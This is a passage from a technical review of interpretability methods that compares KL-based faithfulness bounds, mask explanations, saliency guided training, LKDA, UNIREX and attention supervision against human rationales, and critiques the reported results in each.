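If the KL is at most 0.02 nats, the absolute differences in class probabilities sum to at most 0.2. Total gains must equal total losses, so no class's probability can change by more than 0.1. This limit is close to the best possible, because moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) already gives a KL of 0.0204 nats.

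FACE roughly reaches this level on CelebA, where its average KL is 0.021. Its KL is 0.220 on ImageNet and 0.458 on COCO, which would allow the probability of a single class to shift by up to 0.33 and 0.48, respectively. Those limits are too loose for anyone who wants to know how confident the model was.

The CelebA figure is also an average, which can hide large errors. Suppose an explanation reproduces the model's output exactly on 99 images, but on the hundredth it gives 8% to a label the model gives 90%. That image has a KL of 1.96, yet the average is just under 0.02. An average of 0.02 implies only that at most one in ten images has a KL of 0.2 or more. Researchers who want to rely on the bound for individual predictions should report the largest KL or a high percentile.

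Even on a single image, a low KL doesn't guarantee the same decision. If the model gives (0.52, 0.48) and the explanation gives (0.48, 0.52), the top label changes even though the KL is only 0.003. A KL of at most 0.02 guarantees the same top label only when that label's probability is more than 0.2 above the runner-up's.

Pinsker's inequality also has no bearing on whether the model uses the concepts. The loss depends on U and W only through their product, and different concepts can have the same product. Suppose two concepts are fur, with strength u₁, and ears, with strength u₂, and fur is always at least as strong as ears. Then:

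u₁ · fur + u₂ · ears = (u₁ − u₂) · fur + u₂ · (fur + ears)

The right-hand side describes the same activations using a fur concept and a combined fur-and-ears concept. Both descriptions have the same reconstruction error and KL, so no value of λ can favour one over the other. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the KL term helps separate useful concepts from spurious ones, but it can do so only when the concepts lead to different reconstructions.

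Akash and colleagues found a related effect in practice when they let the concept strengths vary freely instead of fixing them with the image-text model. Agreement on the top label stayed at 1.000, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Both versions kept the same decisions, but the concepts they used differed greatly in importance to the classifier. Kůr and colleagues likewise state that their guarantees cover how well concepts recover the output, and that the concepts' meaning must be evaluated separately.

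### Masks that preserve the output

Suhail and colleagues apply the frozen-model argument to pixels in their work on activation matching. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, extend the method to more networks and use the masks to trace which internal channels are active. For each image, they train a small network from scratch to produce a mask, with a value m between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They multiply the image by the mask and run both versions through the frozen classifier. The loss has seven terms:

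| Term | What it penalises | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | differences in internal activations | the same output through different internal states |
| KL | differences in the full output | the right label with distorted probabilities elsewhere |
| Top-label cross-entropy | low confidence in the original label | a change of label |
| Area | the sum of the mask values | keeping the whole image |
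| Binarisation | the sum of m(1 − m) | dimming the image instead of removing pixels |
| Total variation | differences between neighbouring mask values | scattered specks |
| Robustness | low confidence in the original label after noise fills the removed area | dependence on what lies outside the mask |

The binarisation term closes a loophole in the area term. A mask with the value 0.3 everywhere has an area of 30% but leaves the entire picture visible at lower brightness.

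Suhail and colleagues tested some of these terms by changing their weights and showing the resulting pictures. With only the matching terms, the mask kept nearly the whole image. Without the area term, the mask grew to cover the whole object. They didn't report a version without KL, so KL's separate contribution is unknown.

They also report no KL values and no scores over a whole dataset. Their evidence is individual pictures, with the share of pixels kept (about 5% for a dog and 2% for an otter) and the classifier's confidence before and after masking. By Pinsker's inequality, if a label's probability changes by d, the KL is at least 2d². The table gives this minimum for the eight images for which *EXP-CAM* reports both confidences.

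| Image | Confidence, full image | Confidence, masked image | KL at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entlebucher dog | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Zucchini | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Granny Smith apples | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Jackfruit | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Basketball | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| Aircraft carrier | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| Charger, misclassified as a radio | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

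Confidence rose in all eight, and in six the output clearly differs from the original. These masks preserve the label but not the probabilities, which is much less than the frozen-model argument requires.

Top-label cross-entropy favours overconfidence, and the loss weights strengthen that effect. Where Suhail and colleagues list the weights, the cross-entropy weight is between 3 and 16 times the KL weight. Ignoring the other terms, the loss is lowest when the confidence equals an average of the model's own confidence and 1, weighted by the KL and cross-entropy weights respectively. For the apples, the KL weight was 0.64 and the cross-entropy weight was 10, so the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95, although the classifier gave the full image only 0.10.

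The masks may still be useful for diagnosing errors. When a classifier mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask kept mainly the decorative print on the seat. The print is a plausible cause of the mistake, but the mask shows only that it was enough to produce the label, and another region might have been enough too. In a picture of several otters, the method produced a separate mask for each animal, and each mask is a candidate explanation of the same label.

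### Masked images are unlike the training data

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blacked out looks very different from the photographs the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's output may depend on the black area or the outline of the mask as well as on the remaining pixels. This undermines the frozen-model argument. The divergence may be large because the input is strange, even though the mask kept all the relevant evidence. It may also be small because the outline of the mask encodes the original prediction.

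Suhail and colleagues don't discuss this problem, although unfamiliar inputs could also explain the rise in confidence. Their robustness term comes closest to addressing it. It fills the removed area with random noise and requires the label to stay the same, which should discourage masks that work only against black. But random noise is also unlike any photograph, and the term checks only the label, not the full output. They don't report how often the label stayed the same. A stronger check would fill the removed area with pieces of other photographs and measure the KL again.

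FACE is less exposed to the problem. Its crops still look like photographs, and the rebuilt activations pass through only the final layer and a softmax, which leaves less room for erratic behaviour than a whole network does. However, FACE explains only the last step of the computation, not how the network got from pixels to those activations.

Researchers could also train the classifier on masked images until such inputs are familiar, but they would then be explaining a different model.

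## The case for training the model until its explanations carry its predictions

Some researchers deliberately change the model. They argue that training can make an erratic model less erratic, whereas a better explanation method can only describe it more accurately.

The argument applies to gradient maps, which score each pixel or word by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. Ismail and colleagues note that in a normally trained network these scores can swing sharply when the input barely changes, so the maps look noisy. Smoothing the maps afterwards makes them easier to read. But according to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), a smoothed map in effect explains a smoother version of the network and is less faithful to the original. If training makes the network smoother instead, the plain gradient describes the model that people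 use.

There is also a computational argument for training a model to explain itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, study the smallest set of input features that keeps a network's predicted class the same when all other features take fixed values. They prove that finding this set is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and that even roughly approximating its size is NP-hard. Methods for frozen models therefore rely on heuristics. A model that learns to report a small sufficient set avoids the search, though its set is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

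### Saliency guided training

Ismail and colleagues' method, saliency guided training, repeats four steps on every batch of training data:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each feature of the input X.
2. Mask the k features with the lowest gradients to get X̃. Pixels get random values, and each low-ranked word gives way to the last high-ranked word before it.
3. Run the network on X̃.
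4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss below.

loss = cross-entropy( f(X), label ) + λ · KL( f(X) || f(X̃) )

They set λ to 1 throughout and masked half the pixels in images and 60% to 80% of the words in texts. Their printed formula ranks features by signed gradient, so taken literally it would first mask the features with the most negative gradients, although they regard those features as informative. Anyone who implements the method should rank by absolute value, as *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) does in a later version of the method.

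The KL term shrinks the gradients of the masked features. Suppose there are two labels, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Let g_i be the gradient of the difference between their logits with respect to feature i, and let d_i be the change that masking makes to that feature. For small changes:

KL( f(X) || f(X̃) ) ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · ( Σ g_i · d_i )²

The sum covers only the masked features. Because the replacement pixels are random, the terms won't reliably cancel, so the network has to make each masked g_i small. This penalty doesn't apply to the other features.

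But the network can also lower the loss by becoming more confident, because of the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty falls to about a sixteenth even if the logit gradients stay the same. Ismail and colleagues report accuracy but not whether confidence rose, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

### Results on text

Ismail and colleagues tested the method on three ERASER datasets: film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against source texts) and e-SNLI (deciding how two sentences relate). They scored plain gradients and two refinements: integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Each cell gives the score after normal training, then after guided training, except for random words, which have a single score.

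| Dataset and measure | Random words | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.056 | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.198 → 0.256 | 0.265 → 0.306 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.001 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.058 | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.117 → 0.118 | 0.099 → 0.104 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.294 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.034 → 0.008 | 0.054 → 0.002 |
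| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.003 | 0.012 → 0.011 | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.005 → 0.004 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.366 | 0.420 → 0.387 | 0.476 → 0.455 | 0.461 → 0.419 |

On film reviews, all three kinds of explanation improved on both measures, even though training used only the plain gradient to choose what to mask. The benefit therefore isn't limited to the explanation method used in training.

The sufficiency scores on the other two datasets are much weaker evidence. Random words scored better than every explanation there, before and after guided training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that cutting a text down to a few words may itself have an adversarial effect on the network. On FEVER, removing the top-ranked words lowered the model's probability by less than 0.01 on average, so there was almost no effect for an explanation to identify.

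The film-review comparison also lacks a control, because the paper gives one set of random scores for two different models. Guided training uses many texts with most of their words replaced, so the network's predictions may change less when words are replaced, whichever ones remain. Scoring random words on each model separately would show how much of the fall in sufficiency from 0.042 to 0.013 came from this general robustness.

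Accuracy barely changed, going from 88.9% to 89.8% on film reviews, from 92.0% to 91.5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and from 99.4% to 99.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The main drawback is the extra computation. Memory use doubles, and training on CIFAR-10 went from 118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each to 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or from about 47 minutes to 155.

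### Three removal tests on MNIST

On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black, the background colour, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. It fell faster after guided training for every gradient method they tried.

To see whether that choice mattered, they ran three versions of the test on a normally trained network. The first replaced the top pixels with black, and the second replaced them with the average pixel value. The third, called ROAR, also used the average value but retrained the network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. The three tests gave different curves.

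Both alternatives to black may be flawed. Grey patches, like blacked-out photographs, are unfamiliar inputs that can lower accuracy by themselves. A retrained network can recover the same information from other pixels, so accuracy may stay high even if the original network relied on the removed ones. Ismail and colleagues treat the black version as the ground truth and conclude that removal tests may be unreliable unless researchers know which values are uninformative. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, also warns that these tests are sensitive to the replacement value, the size of the removed regions and the choice between the predicted and the true class.

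This conclusion weakens the paper's text results, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both measured by deleting words, and text has no neutral equivalent of MNIST's black background. Even black isn't perfectly neutral, since erasing part of an 8 can turn it into a 3.

Ismail and colleagues' experiments on synthetic time series avoid much of this difficulty. The informative features are known because the benchmark's designers planted them, and each model has its own random baseline. The experiments measured how precisely and completely six gradient methods found the planted features. Guided training improved 23 of the 24 scores across a convolutional network and a recurrent network with attention over its inputs.

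For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, only 3 of 12 scores improved. The transformers classified at least 99% of the test series correctly with either kind of training, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain the poor result.

### Making one component answer alone

Researchers can also apply the idea to a component of the model instead of a part of the input. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai and Zubiaga, 2023, revised 2024) deals with systems that answer multiple-choice questions. A language model processes the question and an answer option, while a graph encoder processes related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Another layer combines their outputs and scores the option.

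Other researchers have presented the graph links with the highest attention weights as explanations of the answers. Those links can explain an answer only if the answer depends on the graph. When Zhai and Zubiaga disconnected the language model from one such system, GreaseLM, and left the graph encoder to answer alone, accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set fell by 39.7 points.

Their training method, LKDA, computes the answer probabilities twice, once with the language model connected and once with it detached. It adds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs to the ordinary loss. The table gives their test results for three systems. Agreement is the share of questions on which the full and detached versions choose the same answer.

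| System and dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
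| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

The first baseline is uncertain because Zhai and Zubiaga give QA-GNN's original agreement on CommonsenseQA as 75.7% in their text but 39.8% in their table. Their reported gain of 58.9 points matches the table. If the figure in the text were right, the gain would be only 23 points.

The loss trains the model almost directly for agreement, because a divergence of zero guarantees the same top answer. The large rise in agreement therefore shows that the training worked and carried over to new questions, which is a weaker claim than that the explanations are faithful.

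High agreement also shows only that the graph side can produce the answer on its own. The language model might be able to as well, and the full system might still rely on it. The obvious test is to detach the graph encoder instead and see whether the answers change, but Zhai and Zubiaga don't report doing this.

Their closest experiment removes nodes from the graph encoder's last layer. With 10% removed, the original QA-GNN's accuracy stayed roughly level, while the LKDA version's fell by about 10%. Zhai and Zubiaga conclude that LKDA's explanations capture the critical links better. But the LKDA version also declined faster than the original when they removed nodes at random, which suggests that it depends more on the graph as a whole rather than that its attention weights pick out the right links.

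In the LKDA systems, removing high-attention nodes lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, so the attention weights carry some information. Zhai and Zubiaga didn't run random removal on the original systems, so it's impossible to tell whether training made the weights any better.

It is also unclear how much text still reaches the graph encoder after they detach the language model. They leave the node features unchanged, and their appendix describes input node features computed from the question and answer by RoBERTa-Large, which the systems also use to read the text. The detached system may therefore be answering partly from text, which might help explain why it matches the full system so closely. An experiment with text-free node features would test this.

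### Why UNIREX prefers a margin to KL

A model that can answer from its explanation alone may still ignore that explanation when it has the full input. UNIREX therefore trains for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chan and colleagues run the classifier on the full text, on the highest-scoring words alone, and on the text without those words. The loss is lower when the classifier predicts well from the kept words (sufficiency) and poorly from the remainder (comprehensiveness). They average it over explanations that keep 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

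Choosing the top words is an all-or-nothing step, so the gradient of this loss can't pass through the choice to the word scores. The gradient instead updates the classifier, and also the text encoder if the classifier and the extractor share one. The classifier learns to depend on the words the extractor picks, while the extractor's scores come from a fixed rule or from training on human highlights.

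For sufficiency, UNIREX uses a one-sided loss on the correct label, with a margin that stops the loss from falling without limit. Chan and colleagues prefer this loss to KL mainly because of the following results on sentences from film reviews, shown with standard deviations over three runs.

| Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.306 ± 0.098 | 0.131 ± 0.005 | 93.06% |
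| Absolute difference | 0.278 ± 0.058 | 0.143 ± 0.008 | 93.78% |
| Margin | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 93.68% |

Chan and colleagues describe the margin loss as only slightly better than KL on faithfulness, and even that may overstate its advantage. It leads KL on sufficiency by 0.018, not much more than the spread between runs, and is marginally behind on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency score also favours the margin loss, because both reward kept words that make the classifier more confident than the full text does, while KL penalises that extra confidence. If Chan and colleagues had scored the finished models by KL, the order might have been different.

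Adding the comprehensiveness loss made a larger difference. Training for sufficiency alone, as saliency guided training does, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.166 and a sufficiency of 0.152. Training for both raised comprehensiveness to 0.302 and lowered sufficiency to 0.113.

### How much of the gain needs a new model

Chan and colleagues ran two other experiments that help distinguish improving the explanations from making the classifier fit them more easily. In one, they trained classifiers to fit arbitrary explanations. In the other, they left the classifier unchanged and computed integrated gradients more accurately by using more steps along the path from the blank input.

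| Explanation | Classifier trained to fit it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | no | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | no | 0.265 | 0.199 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 steps | no | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | yes | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Random words | yes | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words that annotators marked | yes | 0.232 | 0.249 |
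| Reverse of the annotators' marks | yes | 0.242 | 0.357 |

Increasing the number of steps from 3 to 50, without changing the classifier, gave 84% of the improvement in comprehensiveness that retraining gave and 68% of the improvement in sufficiency. Much of the original unreliability therefore came from a crude approximation rather than from how the classifier computes. This weakens the case for changing the model, at least on this dataset.

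Retraining still has a speed advantage. Each explanation takes 12 times as long with 50 steps as with 3. UNIREX's learned extractor with a shared encoder is about 100 times faster than the 50-step version and reaches a sufficiency of 0.113, though it also needs human highlights for training.

The arbitrary explanations show that training can inflate comprehensiveness. Random words scored 0.171, while 3-step integrated gradients scored 0.119 on the normal classifier. The classifier may have learned to lose confidence whenever words are missing, since the loss rewards worse predictions on texts with deletions. But random words and reversed marks both had worse sufficiency than the untrained baseline. It is harder to make an arbitrary explanation look good on both measures than on one, which supports Chan and colleagues' decision to train for and report both.

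### Replications and successors

Later researchers have found smaller gains from saliency guided training than Ismail and colleagues did. Chan and colleagues tested it on five text datasets and grouped it with the methods that preserved task performance but had low faithfulness. They used 3-step integrated gradients to reduce computation, which may have put saliency guided training at a disadvantage.

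Karkehabadi and colleagues reran Ismail and colleagues' experiment on images. On MNIST, they measured accuracy as they removed the most important pixels. The area under this accuracy curve fell from 5,353 to 4,459, or 17% (lower is better), compared with a fall from 3,360 to 1,818, or 46%, in the original experiment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 94.6% to 92.8%, compared with a drop of half a point in the original, but rose slightly on three other image datasets.

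The two studies used different networks and may have used different settings. Karkehabadi and colleagues list a masking share of 25% and a KL weight of 0.1, where the original study used 50% and 1, but they don't say clearly whether they also used their listed settings in the rerun.

The paper's own method, SaliencyDecor, keeps the forward KL term and adds a penalty on correlations between the network's internal features. According to the paper, these correlations spread gradients over redundant inputs. SaliencyDecor reached an area of 3,707 on MNIST and an accuracy of 95.1% on CIFAR-10. The paper gives no score for removing random pixels, so the lower area may partly reflect a network that is more fragile in general.

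*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to fool it. This training made the saliency maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the input, but it could reduce another measure, output-side stability. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored that stability and kept most of the sparsity.

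Bassan and colleagues go further and train the network to output its explanation alongside its prediction. Their method, sufficient subset training, combines the usual task loss with a penalty on the size of the chosen subset and a cross-entropy term that trains the network to predict the same class from the masked input as from the full one. Since the target is only the predicted class, the network doesn't have to preserve its original confidence.

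They compared it with methods that search for subsets in normally trained networks. In the ImageNet test below, a subset counts as faithful if the predicted class stays the same under an adversarial attack on all the other pixels.

| Method | Share of image kept | Faithful subsets | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 seconds |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 seconds |
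| Gradient search | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 seconds |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 seconds |

The speed advantage is very large, but the faithfulness scores come from different networks. Only the retrained network was trained on images attacked this way, so its score reflects both the quality of the subset and the network's robustness. Retraining also lowered accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet, but by less than 1% on two text datasets.

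On MNIST, a version trained with random values in the masked pixels kept 0.65% of each image, or about five pixels, and the predicted class stayed the same 99.1% of the time. Five pixels are unlikely to show a person why an image is a 7, and the network could be using their positions as a code for the answer.

### The objection that the model was changed

All of these methods explain the retrained model. Suppose a bank's model rejected someone's loan application last year, and the bank has since retrained it to give clearer explanations. The new model may explain how it would decide the case today, but the applicant wants to know why the old one rejected the application. An outside auditor has the same problem and may not be able to retrain the model.

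Similar accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because two models can be right equally often on different cases. LKDA raised QA-GNN's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 9.6 points, so the model must have changed its answer on at least 9.6% of the questions. Where accuracy stayed level, the model could have changed many answers or none. Zhai and Zubiaga report agreement between the two versions of the retrained system, but not between the retrained system and the original.

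One argument for retraining is that people will use the new model. This argument is convincing when a developer retrains before release, because nobody needs an explanation from the original model if it never made a real decision. The developer can also measure the loss of accuracy first and decide whether clearer explanations are worth that loss.

Developers don't always have to train a new model from scratch. Ismail and colleagues fine-tuned a normally trained MNIST network with their method, which lowered the area under the accuracy curve to 2,259. That is 71% of the improvement they got by using the method from the start. Fine-tuning should change the original model less than full retraining would, but they don't report how many predictions changed. A developer could measure the change with the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on full inputs, and add that divergence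 to the loss to limit it.

Even when replacing the model is acceptable, training also risks making an explanation true by making the model rely on worse evidence. When Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to fit the reverse of the annotators' marks, its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.8% for the normal classifier, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. If that classifier had come to depend on words that people consider irrelevant, an explanation that highlighted them would be faithful, but the normal classifier would be the better one to use.

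## The case for matching importance maps to human evidence

Some researchers try to keep models from relying on the wrong evidence by using human annotations to train them to rely on the evidence people would use.

A label gives a network the right answer but not the reason for it. If negative reviews in the training data often mention a sequel, a classifier that relies on the word "sequel" may score as well as one that relies on "dreadful". An annotator who marks "dreadful" as evidence supplies the missing reason. The argument is that training the model to bring its importance map closer to such marks should lead it to base its correct answers on the right evidence, and so to keep working when "sequel" stops being a useful clue.

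Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, found this kind of error in the best existing classifier of aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. In more than 10% of the tweets it labelled aggressive, the classifier relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on". Inserting "on" into 800 harmless tweets made it label about 5% of them aggressive. Such a false alarm could lead people to treat an innocent teenager as a threat. The classifier's overall score did not reveal the problem.

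### The loss on attention

Unlike raw gradients, attention weights need no conversion before KL divergence can compare them with a human map. The aggression study and Zhong and colleagues' sentiment study use the same construction. If annotators mark d words in a text, the human map A and the training loss are:

A(i) = 1/d for each marked word, and 0 for every other word

loss = classification loss + λ · KL(A || attention)

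Suppose the text is "The plot is truly dreadful" and an annotator marks the last two words.

| Word | Human map | Attention | Gradient on the attention logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| plot | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| is | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| truly | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| dreadful | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Only the marked words count towards the divergence, which is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) = 1.06. With λ at 0.3, the value in the sentiment study, this adds 0.32 to the loss. Training lowers the attention on "plot" more than on any other word. Because the human map gives every marked word the same weight, training also raises the attention on "truly" twice as strongly as on "dreadful", although "dreadful" carries the sentiment.

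This divergence doesn't include the prediction. If training moves the attention to 0.47 on each marked word and 0.02 on each of the others, the divergence falls to 0.06, whether the classifier labels the review negative or positive. The classification loss rewards the correct label and the KL term rewards attention that matches the human marks, but neither requires the label to depend on the marked words.

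### Early results on text

The task in the sentiment study is to determine how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. Attention supervision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of opinions in news, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GoodFor/BadFor, which records whether one thing helps or harms another. Just 100 annotated examples raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, by about 2.5 points.

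Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the trained attention was faithful. They masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, to reach it. For correct predictions on GoodFor/BadFor, training reduced this number from 8.5 to 2.0. On MPQA it was still 17 after training, which is worse than checking words at random. Yet accuracy on MPQA had improved, and crowd workers found the trained maps more plausible, preferring them in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%.

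Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the count of 17. MPQA annotations average more than four words and include fillers, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", while GoodFor/BadFor annotations average fewer than two. But fillers can't fully explain so high a count. If the most influential word were usually marked, readers would find it among the first few words, so the model must often have relied most on a word that nobody marked.

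Human approval of an explanation can't reveal this problem. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) also found that people judged explanations from supervised attention better, but this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

The aggression study gives the defenders better evidence, because some of its measures don't use attention. The table shows results for the same network with and without the attention loss.

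| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| F-score, averaged over three classes | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Tweets where the most influential word is one that experts marked | 50% | 69% |
| False alarms from inserting "on" into 800 tweets | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| False alarms from inserting "into" | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| False alarms from inserting "a" | 16.2 | 13.5 |

Across the six inserted words in the main results, false alarms fell by 39%. The typical effect is probably smaller, because Zhong and colleagues moved other words, whose results were not significant, to an appendix. Still, the network's responses to changed inputs improved even though the loss acted only on the attention map.

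The accuracy gains have not carried over to every task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) applied attention supervision to four language models on 14 tasks and raised average performance on only six to eight of them, depending on the model. *CAMAL* (2026), which supervises attention with outlines of image regions, reports better attention as the main benefit and modest gains on the task itself.

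### How a model can decide by another route

In both 2019 studies, the classifier receives the sum of the words' vectors weighted by attention, so a word with almost no attention contributes almost nothing directly. But the networks are LSTMs, which read a text in sequence, so the vector for "dreadful" also carries information about "plot". The classifier can put nearly all its attention on "dreadful", as the annotator wants, and still base its decision on "plot". Zhong and colleagues warn that a model may have such a hidden pathway.

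This can happen even more easily in transformers, because every layer mixes information between words, and a loss on the last layer's attention doesn't control what the earlier layers mixed in. Other internal targets have the same weakness. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) applies KL to a network's feature maps, but one position in a deep feature map can depend on a large part of the input.

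Attention supervision can change a network's behaviour if using the marked words is easier for the network than passing other information through them. The aggression results suggest that this was often the case, but the MPQA results show that we can't assume it.

### Evidence retrieval with aligned attention

In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) apply the loss to a transformer that ranks the passages of a clinical trial report by how well they answer a question about a treatment. Experts had marked the evidence in 3,393 reports, and the human map gives nouns and verbs in that evidence more weight than fillers like "the". The loss pulls the last layer's attention towards this map.

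In the table, recall is the share of relevant passages that the system finds with its first choice, and overlap measures agreement with the words that experts marked.

| λ | Recall | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.106 | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.529 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.528 |

Sufficiency improved by more than half, which Vargas and colleagues present as a gain in faithfulness. But comprehensiveness hardly changed, and recall fell by 13%. Overlap with the experts' evidence also hardly changed, so sufficiency probably did not improve because attention moved to that evidence.

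The printed formula may explain the small change in overlap. It applies a second softmax to attention weights that already sum to one, which makes any map nearly flat. For a passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with 20 equally weighted evidence tokens, spreading attention evenly over the whole passage gives a divergence of 1.86, and dividing it equally among the evidence tokens gives 1.81. If the code follows the formula, better attention could hardly lower the loss.

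### Testing maps and behaviour separately

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) test directly whether a model's behaviour changes when its importance maps do. They paste pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and train networks to name the item. In 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, a shortcut reveals the correct class: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The exact outline of the clothing serves as the human map.

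They compare four training objectives, each added to the classification loss:

| Objective | What it rewards | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the correct label when only the clothing is visible | the input |
| Uncertainty | equal probabilities for all classes when the clothing is covered | the input |
| Invariance | no importance outside the clothing | the map |
| Alignment | a gradient map that matches the clothing's outline | the map |

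The study uses KL only in its uncertainty objective. Its alignment objective uses cosine similarity, so the study tests matching importance maps to human evidence, but not with KL. Neither version of the matching loss uses the model's prediction.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with several random seeds, and measured four outcomes.

The sufficiency objective gave the clearest accuracy gains on images where the shortcut no longer indicated the class. Training on altered inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the two map objectives gained at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective worked best against the square and strongly predictive backgrounds, because keeping only the clothing removes both. It helped less against the tint because the tint also covers the clothing.

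To test which evidence the networks used, they were shown the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. The sufficiency objective again shifted the networks towards the clothing most reliably, while invariance and alignment produced smaller and less consistent shifts.

The ranking reversed for **plausibility**. The map objectives raised the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while the sufficiency objective raised it less. The improvement was clear in gradient-based maps, which resemble the one in the training loss, but weaker in maps from methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Those methods measure the network's responses, so the weaker improvement also suggests that training changed the gradient-based maps more than the network's behaviour.

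Faithfulness was measured by removing pixels in order of importance and checking how soon the prediction changed. No objective improved faithfulness consistently. On images with the most predictive backgrounds, the sufficiency objective made the ResNet more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

These results weaken the case for matching maps, but the exact gains are uncertain. In the main analysis, the researchers chose each loss weight from five options by its accuracy on the same test images they used to report the gain. This favours every objective, so it more likely inflated the gains than changed their order.

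### Why accuracy improved in VisFIS

The four objectives come from *VisFIS*, an earlier study with a more favourable result for matching maps. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer questions about images, with annotations of the objects that matter to each question. They built a second test set with a different mix of questions and answers, so that guessing from a question's wording would help less. The table gives results for one model on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's map and the human one, multiplied by 100.

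| Training | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, shifted test | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| With alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| With sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| With all four objectives | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |

Alignment gave the largest gain of any single objective on the shifted test, which contradicts the pattern in Dembinsky and colleagues' results. When Ying and colleagues replaced the human annotations in the full method with random ones, accuracy on the shifted test fell to 33.3%, below that of training on labels alone. They needed this control because earlier methods had improved accuracy just as much with random annotations.

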